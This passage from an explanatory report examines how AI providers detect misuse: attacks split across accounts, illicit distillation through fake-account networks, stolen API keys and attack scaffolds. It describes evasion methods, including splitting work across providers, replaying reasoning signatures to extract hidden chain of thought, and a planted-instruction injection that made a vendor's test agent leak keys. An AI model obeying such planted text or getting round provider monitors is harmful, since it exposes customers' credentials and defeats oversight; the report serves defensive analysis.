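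Its memory covers a much shorter period than GTG-1002's campaign lasted. One processor could hold about 6 million past requests, roughly an hour of traffic at full speed. Merging similar entries extends that period, and detection remained good until the memory could hold less than about a quarter of the traffic in the test. But a provider would need far more hardware to compare requests made weeks apart, even if its retention rules let it keep them.

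### How far the results carry over to real traffic

Misuse was far more common in these tests than it probably is in practice. Even in the cross-account experiment, which had a hundred legitimate cases for each case of misuse, misuse was about a thousand times as common as the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000. The table applies each detector's false-positive rate to 10 million legitimate cases.

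| Experiment | Caught without memory | Caught with memory | False-positive rate with memory | False alarms per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, full history | 78% | 96% | up to 10% of agent records | up to 1,000,000 |
| Isak and Dressman, Magnet | 45% | 75% | about 3.6% of user histories | about 360,000 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026, larger background | 55% | 66% | 1.47% of conversations | 147,000 |
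| TwinGate | no matched figure | 77% | under 0.2% of requests | under 20,000 |

The rows use different units, which makes TwinGate look better by comparison. An agent session can contain forty requests, and if errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request would interrupt almost 8% of such sessions. Magnet's rate is also imprecise because it is based on only about six false alarms. At these rates, a provider would need a second check before letting any of these detectors block customers.

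The harmless examples were also often too easy to recognise. Many of Magnet's were everyday chatbot conversations, which have little in common with an attack. The cross-account experiment used software work as its benign traffic and treated every exploit exercise as forbidden. It therefore measured how well a monitor distinguishes hacking from programming, but did not measure how well it distinguishes criminals from authorised testers.

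Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who include two of TwinGate's developers, built a much harder benign set in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They started with 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed a detector to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Each of the ten policies they tested, including an adapted TwinGate, either failed to stop the attacks or broke those limits. On families of tasks that were new to the detectors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

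The reason is partly mathematical. If an attacker needs a piece of code that *c* legitimate users also request, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs, a detector that stops the attacker with probability *r* must also block at least *rc* legitimate requests on average. Every piece in the dataset had at least ten legitimate counterparts. Even a detector that recognised every piece perfectly would have had to refuse about 17.5% of the matched legitimate requests to disrupt all 91 tasks.

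That result assumes that the attacker's accounts leave no usable link and that legitimate users' accounts look equally new. The same paper shows that a detector can do much better against a fixed attack if legitimate requests keep coming from recognisable groups of customers, though this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. The researchers don't claim to know how real requests are grouped. A provider could measure that in its own records and also find out how often legitimate customers ask for the pieces an attack needs.

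Another weakness in the evidence is that the attacks came from benchmarks, models that the researchers ran, or testers who were in effect hired to work on set exercises. A detector can learn patterns specific to the model that split the tasks. TwinGate's developers checked for this by leaving one of their three splitting models out of training, and performance dropped only slightly. But the omitted model and one of the remaining two were both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, so the detector had still been trained on output from a related model.

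An attacker can also divide the work between providers. Isak and Dressman suggest that sending each piece to the model least likely to refuse it would probably make attacks more successful, but they did not test this. Dividing the work would also weaken detection. If the eleven steps in the earlier calculation went to two providers, one would see six steps and reach odds of about 1 to 137, while the other would see five and reach about 1 to 412. Neither would have much reason to suspect the customer unless they shared their records.

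## Networks of fake accounts that copy a model's abilities

Distillation is training a weaker model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes illicit when a company uses it to copy a competitor's model without permission.

The harm in illicit distillation comes from the total number of answers collected. The copying company gathers thousands or millions of them on the subjects where it wants its student model to improve. Each request can be an ordinary question about code or data, and the company can spread the requests over as many accounts as it can get.

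Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese AI laboratories therefore buy access from proxy resellers. These businesses, also known as transfer stations, open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and some also use stolen API keys. They spread customers' requests across the accounts and cloud platforms that offer Claude, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

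Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts from such sellers. This is especially hard to detect from usage records, because the requests came from ordinary users and SenseTime needed no account. Anthropic also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax built it to collect training data.

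### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

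Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

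Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods but are hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May or later, the September count includes another 122 million. If those all came after 5 June, Alibaba averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day for eight weeks. Or Anthropic may have later linked Alibaba to earlier traffic it had missed in June. The September report also describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size, but does not explain how these relate to the earlier 25,000.

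An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as its Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up material it had already collected. The totals measure how heavily these companies used Claude, not how much their models improved as a result.

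### Why limits on each account fail

The simplest defence would be to limit the number of requests per account. Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts shows why that fails. Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests went through 5,380 accounts over ten days:

300,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 5,380 ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day

The same calculation is possible for four other sets of figures.

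| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | at most about 860 |

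The system administrator's agent in the opening example called the model forty times to complete one task. At forty calls per task, Moonshot's average account did about one task a week. Alibaba's accounts did at most about 21 a day at the peak, which a programmer running several coding agents could match.

Use could have been uneven across accounts, which the averages don't show. If only a tenth of Moonshot's accounts were active on any given day, each active account would have sent about 56 requests that day on average, still fewer than in two of the administrator's tasks.

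A limit does make copying more expensive, because a company that wants *V* requests a day under a limit of *L* per account needs at least *V*/*L* accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak, and so more false identities and payment cards. But the reseller with 20,000 accounts already operated on nearly that scale, and the same limit would stop a legitimate agent during its third task of the day. A limit low enough to affect Moonshot's average account would stop the administrator's agent at about its sixth step. A useful count has to add up requests across accounts, so the provider must first work out which accounts belong together.

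### Signals that link accounts

Anthropic has described several signals it used to link accounts. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI listed more signals in an advisory of 8 September 2026, which accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory in detail.

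DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which a provider can detect from billing records without reading any prompts. However, Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which can give each account a different card number. There can also be a legitimate reason for a shared card, since a company may pay for several teams' accounts with one card.

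**Timing.** DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software takes requests from a common queue and gives each to an available account. Accounts sharing a queue may start and stop together, or become busier when another account stops working. Unrelated accounts can also be synchronised, because thousands of businesses start work at nine o'clock or run automated jobs at midnight. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, since normal customers build up to it.

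Similar prompts from many accounts can be a sign of copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single copy looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer. A provider can match identical text with hashes and reworded versions with embeddings. A popular application can produce similar matches if it sends identical instructions for thousands of customers with their own accounts.

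The campaigns concentrated on abilities valuable to a competing developer, especially coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces scores for training another model. The agencies reported thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. Many legitimate customers also use Claude only for code, so a narrow topic is weak evidence of copying without a link between the accounts.

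Both of these content signals weaken when a laboratory forwards its customers' requests. One of Moonshot's customers uploaded surveillance-camera records, and another was building an internal system for a state-owned company. Such requests are as varied as ordinary traffic because real users wrote them, although any instruction the laboratory adds could still reveal the forwarding.

Anthropic compared the IP addresses from which accounts connected. Resellers can hide their location with residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections, and most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Addresses can still help link an account to a known reseller. In a separate case, Anthropic found that the operator of a new account had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. But an entire office or university may share one address,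 so a match can also link strangers.

Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. These are its most specific attributions, but it has not published the fields it used, so outsiders cannot judge whether a match might be coincidental or planted to mislead. Metadata may also become less reliable because some intermediaries automatically disguise information about their users, according to the agencies' advisory quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

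When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switch models on the same day, one organisation may be controlling them. But the accounts may instead share a coding tool that switches its users to the newest model automatically.

Bans can produce a similar shift. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool. A provider can look for work that stops in one group of accounts and resumes in another. Some accounts in that other pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking the accounts identifies their shared reseller but not necessarily the laboratory behind each request.

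A provider usually needs several signals to link accounts because it has so many pairs to compare. With *n* accounts, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million accounts. If a signal matches one in a million unrelated pairs by chance, it produces about 500,000 false links. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rate reduces the expected number to about 0.5.

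The signals are often not independent. Colleagues at one company may share a payment card, a network address, working hours and a set of prompts. The provider would be right to link their accounts, but it would still have to show that the group is copying the model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation.

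### Bans, classifiers and hidden reasoning

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole network, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. After an individual ban, a reseller can replace the account and learn which behaviour to avoid. But if Anthropic waits to identify the rest of the network, the copying may continue, and the company has not published how long it usually waits. Alibaba's move to another pool shows that even a ban on thousands of accounts can leave the customer with access.

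Anthropic also uses classifiers that look for attempts to extract a model's abilities. When it is confident that requests belong to such a campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts. Some classifiers look for requests designed to reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

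One laboratory tested these defences with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Defences that block most techniques therefore give limited protection if attackers can keep testing and reuse what works. Anthropic has published no catch rate or false-positive rate for the classifiers.

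Another defence is to withhold the full reasoning. Claude returns a summary and a signature, which is a code that Anthropic's system uses to retrieve the original reasoning when the conversation continues. Moonshot got around this by saving the signature, starting a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. Anthropic says DeepSeek used the same method.

Anthropic introduced a restriction called preserved thinking with its Fable 5.1 model. In multi-turn conversations, new API accounts can no longer change the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning. Attackers had often edited this material to make Claude reveal the reasoning. As Anthropic describes it, the restriction covers only new accounts, so a reseller with older accounts might avoid it. It also does not hide Claude's final answers, code or tool calls, which another company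 can still use for training. Anthropic can separately require suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

More controversially, the US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse or altered answers without telling them. For example, a provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning or vary the style. This would make it harder for attackers to learn which techniques work. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why. Unlike a banned customer, they would not know there was a restriction to appeal.

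### Other customers on the same network

Acting against a whole network can also harm people who are not involved in distillation. If a reseller spreads all its customers' requests evenly across its accounts, each account mixes the laboratory's requests with other customers', so banning the accounts cuts off every customer. Some of the other customers may be knowingly avoiding Anthropic's regional restrictions, while others may not know how the service gets its access.

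The mixture can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. For example, the account that Anthropic linked through shared proxies served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. An investigator who treated the account as a single user would have attributed that research to all the other customers too.

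Anthropic received data from people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests from customers who believed they were using those companies' own models, and DeepSeek selected some of them by their coding software. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in this material, and working passwords and keys in other forwarded requests. It could report these details only because it could read the content, so the investigation depended on private information from people who were not its customers.

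### What others have confirmed

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV Profit, notes that cheaper competitors could undercut the company as it prepares to go public. In its June letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and restrict their access to advanced chips. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which the company defends as fair use. These circumstances make independent checks of Anthropic's attributions more important, but they don't make the attributions wrong.

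OpenAI has made similar accusations, saying in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data to train a competing model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for large-scale distillation in early 2026. Google published a threat tracker on the practice that year. According to Bloomberg, the three American companies have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic said in February that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their systems. The partners' reports make it more likely that the campaigns were real, but they do not verify Anthropic's counts, and the partners also compete with the accused companies.

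The government advisory provides some support from outside the industry. Five of the six companies it names are among the seven in Anthropic's September report. The sixth is StepFun, while Anthropic's list adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. But the agencies pointed to industry disclosures about proxy networks and repeated the detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so their findings are not fully independent of Anthropic's. They gave the overall scale only as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which is too vague to test Anthropic's figures.

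The agencies and Anthropic also differ on Moonshot. The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In a description of Moonshot's campaign published two days later, Anthropic did not mention Fable and said that the forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to its Opus models. Both statements could be true, since Moonshot may have run more than one campaign.

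Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came outside normal business hours. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race.

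China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's claims as groundless in fact and law. According to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and said that American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused some American AI companies of imposing unfair geographic restrictions. The statement mostly concerns whether distillation is legitimate and does not address the fake accounts or the forwarded requests. An outside investigator would need access to Anthropic's account records to check those claims, and neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have reported an outside review.

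## Attacks run on stolen API keys

A reseller's fake account usually carries some trace of the fraud, such as a disposable email address or a virtual card. When someone steals a real customer's API key, the name, payment card and contract on the account are all genuine, and the account may have years of ordinary use behind it. The only thing wrong is that the customer did not authorise the person sending the requests.

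Most API keys work for whoever holds them, so the log names the customer as the source of every request both before and after a theft. It therefore doesn't show where the theft broke the chain of authority. Anthropic lists three benefits to thieves: they can hide behind the customer's identity, resell the key, and run attacks at the owner's expense.

### From LLMjacking to Storm-2139

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for illegally accessing a language model, most often with stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who took cloud credentials from a vulnerable web system and used them to target ten cloud-hosted model services. They intended to sell the access to other criminals. A few months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold increase in requests during July 2024.

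Many of the buyers wanted chatbots. The security company Permiso investigated several hijacked AWS accounts and found that none of the owners had turned on full logging, so they had no record of the prompts. Permiso then turned on logging and deliberately leaked one of its own keys on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), someone picked up the key within minutes and used it for a sexual role-play service, which made more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. Permiso could have told from the number of calls alone that something was wrong, but it needed the text to learn that some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse.

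Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, to generate illicit content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft traced the keys to public websites, from which the thieves had scraped them. TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reports that Microsoft sued the group, which it calls Storm-2139, in December 2024 and later named four people. The suit alleged that the group ran a proxy server that passed paying users' requests to Microsoft. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025) summarises the allegation that these requests imitated legitimate calls and carried compromised keys. If so, their format and credentials would not have exposed them, which may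 be why Microsoft's account starts with the illicit content.

### Hacking campaigns on other people's keys

By 2026, attackers were also using stolen keys to run agents that broke into computer systems. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking hacktivist, labelled GTG-50029, who targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. The hacktivist, apparently working alone, ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. A custom scanner searched public software containers (packaged programs that developers share) for exposed keys and tested the keys it found.

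Anthropic says the hacktivist blended their traffic with that of the keys' owners. Spreading a campaign over several keys leaves a piece of it in each owner's record, as in the experiments with separate accounts. But here each record also contains a real company's work, which makes the pieces harder to notice.

The second group, GTG-50014, consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. In several intrusions they obtained the target's AI keys from its software vendors, so a company could lose its key through no mistake of its own. An attacker used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. One affiliate also kept developing a website that sold stolen payment-card records. Some of that work could look like ordinary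 programming, so a detector for hacking might miss it even if it caught the rest of the theft.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from an AI vendor's automated test environment by planting instructions in material it processed, which caused it to expose its credentials. These included keys for live services from several AI providers. The attacker then switched from their own keys to the vendor's and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign hit roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed.

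Switching keys could itself be useful evidence. If an attack on one target stops under one key and resumes minutes later under another, the provider has reason to suspect that the same person holds both. But the provider has to see both keys and compare the content, so it can't follow the attack to a key from a different provider. Anthropic's accounts of the three cases do not identify the signals that exposed them.

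### A market for attack tools and keys

Some criminals now sell tools designed to run on stolen keys. In October 2026, the security company Bitsight described MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* notes that the number comes from the seller's own dashboard and that Bitsight could not verify it. The advertisement does show that someone thinks there is a market for the tool, whether or not it works.

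Amazon has stronger evidence of stolen keys in use. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, its decoy servers received requests containing the working memory of agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the search for more keys. Amazon cautions that the attackers may not have breached every target in these records.

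Attackers do not seem to have serious trouble getting stolen keys. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login systems company Okta, reports 24 API keys for AI services that still worked in a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers. Google found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

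Stolen keys probably account for only part of AI-assisted crime. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up routine tasks, rather than adopting fully autonomous hacking systems as had been expected. Attackers also have cheap alternatives to stolen keys. An FBI alert, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, said that DeepSeek's low-cost models dominated use on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled.

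### Departure from the owner's habits

Since the account is genuine, a provider has to look for a change in how someone uses it. The provider can build a baseline of the customer's normal use and compare new requests with it.

| Part of the record | Possible sign of theft | Ordinary reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Requests come from a hosting company new to the account | The customer moves its servers |
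| Client software | An attack framework appears beside the usual application | A developer tries a new tool |
| Hours | An office's key becomes busy at 3 a.m. | The office starts a nightly job |
| Models | The key calls models the customer has never used | The customer compares models before upgrading |
| Tools | A customer-service agent starts scanning networks | The security team borrows the key |
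| Subject | A retailer's key carries work on a political party's website | The retailer's web team takes on outside work |
| Spending | Daily cost rises a hundredfold | A product launches, or the customer's own agent runs out of control |

Several changes at once can still have one innocent cause, since a company that launches a product may change its servers, software and spending on the same day. An attack can also fail to show up as a departure from the baseline. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker ran agents inside the victim's cloud systems, so the agents' requests came from the victim's legitimate network addresses.

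Spending is the easiest of these changes to measure, and two thefts from 2026 show how much its usefulness for detecting theft depends on the customer. A three-person software firm in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* dates the theft of the firm's key to 11–12 February. The firm's bill for 48 hours came to $82,314, according to a developer's Reddit post reported in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, from about $6 to about $41,000. Both articles give the rise as 455-fold, which compares the two-day bill with a normal month's.

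The other theft was slower and went unnoticed for longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost a key in March when a researcher's agent dashboard accidentally became public and an attacker asked an agent for the key. The attacker used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, or about $29,000 a day (METR, 2026). METR was used to heavy traffic and to spurious errors about usage limits from its own evaluations. The AI developer had also given it the credits for free, so it received no bill that could have revealed the theft.

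To see the effect of size, suppose that a thief adds $5,000 a day to an account's normal spending. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much spending usually varies from day to day, so the theft would push an average day 5,000/σ standard deviations above normal. The figures in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Average per day | σ | Size of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small customer | $6 | $3 | about 1,700 σ |
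| Large customer, whole account | $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 σ |
| One of the large customer's 100 keys | $500 | $1,000 | 5 σ |

Almost any alarm would catch the thief on the small account, but on the large one, about three in ten ordinary days are at least 0.5 σ above average, if spending follows a bell curve. Adding up three weeks of records would raise the signal to only about 2.3 σ, and only if each day's spending varies independently. Often it doesn't, because a large evaluation can keep spending high for weeks.

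In the last row, the large customer gives each of 100 equal projects its own key. If the projects' spending varies independently, dividing an account into *k* keys makes a theft through one of them stand out √*k* times as much, which is ten times here. The gain would be smaller in practice, because projects often get busy at the same time, for example when a new model comes out.

More baselines also mean more false alarms. If daily spending followed a bell curve, a provider watching a million keys with a threshold of 3 σ would get about 1,350 false alarms a day. Real spending comes in bursts, so the true number would probably be higher. Other parts of the record can help sort these alarms, since a thief whose spending is too small to notice in a large customer's total may still use software or work on a subject that is new for that customer.

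Decoy keys have no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one should trigger an alert, without a baseline of normal activity. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake AWS credentials on a group of decoy servers. One operator took 53 of them over six days and tried them on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. Such an attempt reveals that a thief is active and which address they used, but not which real keys they hold.

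### Who notices, and who warns the owner

The key's owner can best judge whether a request was authorised. METR discovered the theft when it realised that none of its evaluations accounted for the increase in use. But an owner may see only usage totals and, as Permiso's clients found, may have no record of the prompts. The provider can see the requests but does not know whether the owner approved them. The organisation under attack, such as the French retail chain, normally has no way to learn which key the attacker used.

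The provider and the key's owner therefore need to talk to each other, and either may notice the misuse first. METR alerted the AI developer. Amazon notified AWS customers whom the ARTEX campaigns might have affected. Anthropic says it engaged authorities, industry partners and victims over the ShinyHunters cases, but it does not say how soon it contacted the owner of the key that an attacker used for three weeks. According to Okta, some AI providers automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards.

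A provider should be willing to send a warning on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban. A mistaken warning takes the customer a few minutes to deal with, while a mistaken ban can shut down the product of a company that has done nothing except lose a key. The evidence can't be too weak, though, because people stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. After the theft, METR extended its monitoring and also worked to remove "noise" alerts.

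### Keys that expire or do less

Spending caps limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. Okta says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let users set them. If the Mexican firm had been able to enforce a cap of $50 a day, more than eight times its usual spending, it would have lost about $100 in two days. Google Cloud offered budget alerts, but an alert only helps if someone reads it and acts. METR could not set a spending limit on its type of key at the time.

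A customer can also restrict where a key works and what it can do. If the keys in the AI vendor's test environment had worked only from that environment, with one model and a small budget, GTG-50020 could have done much less with them elsewhere. A refused request from an unknown address would also have been a clear warning. These restrictions protect less against an attacker already inside the customer's systems, as in Google's case.

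Short-lived keys give a thief less time. At the average rate of METR's theft, the loss would have been about $1,200 instead of $600,000 if the key had expired after an hour. An hour is still long enough to do harm. The operator in hrbrmstr's test needed ten seconds to try a key, and Cloudflare investigated a case in which attackers used a stolen token for its services to send about 400 requests for database copies within an hour. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that this token had no address restrictions or rate limits, and that Cloudflare did not confirm whether the requests succeeded.

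Expiry also helps little while malware remains on the owner's computer. Software that issues short-lived tokens usually relies on a longer-lived refresh token, which malware can steal too. Anthropic describes one credential-stealing program that kept sending attackers each new session it found on a victim's device. Okta recommends proof of possession, in which the client must prove with every request that it holds a second secret. A copied token is useless without that secret, but an intruder who controls the client can still send requests through it. Proof of possession also does not show who approved the client's work; delegation tokens are designed to record that.

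## Recognising the software that drives the model

Someone who steals a customer's key does not get the customer's software, so he usually connects his own scaffold. The scaffold leaves traces in almost every request, and these traces make up its footprint. A provider can use the scaffold footprint to notice that new software has appeared on an old account, or that accounts with different names and payment cards run the same program.

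### What a scaffold leaves in its requests

Some of these traces are content and others are metadata.

| Trace | What a provider can look for | Content or metadata |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The same fixed text at the start of many conversations | Content, though a stored hash can match exact copies |
| Tool definitions | The same tool names, descriptions and argument formats (schemas) | Content, though some logs keep the names as metadata |
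| Client headers | The program name and version sent with a request | Metadata |
| Required output format | The same fields, lengths and layout in every order for text | Content |
| Memory and instruction files | The same file loaded into many sessions | Content, or a hash of the file |
| Order of tool calls | One tool called over and over, or several in a regular sequence | Metadata if each tool has its own name, content if everything runs through the command line |
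| Missing telemetry | Requests that claim to come from the official client, without the usage reports that client normally sends | Metadata |

Headers are the weakest evidence because the sender can put any name in them. Hashes of a scaffold's instructions are more reliable, but they change whenever the scaffold inserts a different date or target name, so the provider has to separate the fixed parts from the variable ones before hashing. The order of tool calls is harder to disguise because it depends on the work the agent is doing.

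### Attack frameworks and reused instructions

Anthropic's September report gives a clear example of how the order of calls can help identify the software driving a model. A group labelled GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates, used Claude to search security products and network appliances for unknown flaws. Their scaffold loaded a product's software into a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into roughly readable code. The agent called the decompiler thousands of times, in long runs that dominated the record. It then suggested possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested that code on lab copies of the product. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

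A provider could notice those runs from tool names and times alone if the log listed the decompiler by name. If the scaffold had started it from the command line, a log without arguments would have shown thousands of Bash calls instead. But a company checking its own products for flaws could produce the same runs. The stronger sign of an attack was in a separate workflow, in which the group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations. A provider would have to connect the two workflows, and the tools and infrastructure shared across the group's workstreams could help.

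Other attackers used software that anyone can download. GTG-50020, who stole keys from an AI vendor, and GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Anthropic says several operations in its report ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them. GTG-50020 ran an open-source testing platform in which unsupervised worker agents searched websites for common flaws and exploited the ones they found.

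A provider can download a public framework too, run it and record its footprint before an attacker uses it. However, GTG-50020's platform sent its requests through a local gateway, a program that passes requests on to a model. A gateway can replace the original headers with its own, so the provider may recognise only the gateway and not the software behind it. Recognising the gateway can still be useful. Amplifying examined a leaked copy of Claude Code and found that the tool's logging code recognises seven gateways.

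If only one group has a private scaffold, a match on a new account suggests that the same group is behind it. GTG-54002 was a commercial influence operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. It filled about 70 fake news sites with articles, and in every prompt it asked for the same structured data format (JSON), exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

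A smaller operation in Bangladesh, GTG-54006, shows how such a format can link accounts. The operator used a script to request 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 accounts, so each handled only three or four batches on average, far too few to stand out by volume. But the unusual combination of 15, 3 and 15 would recur on every account.

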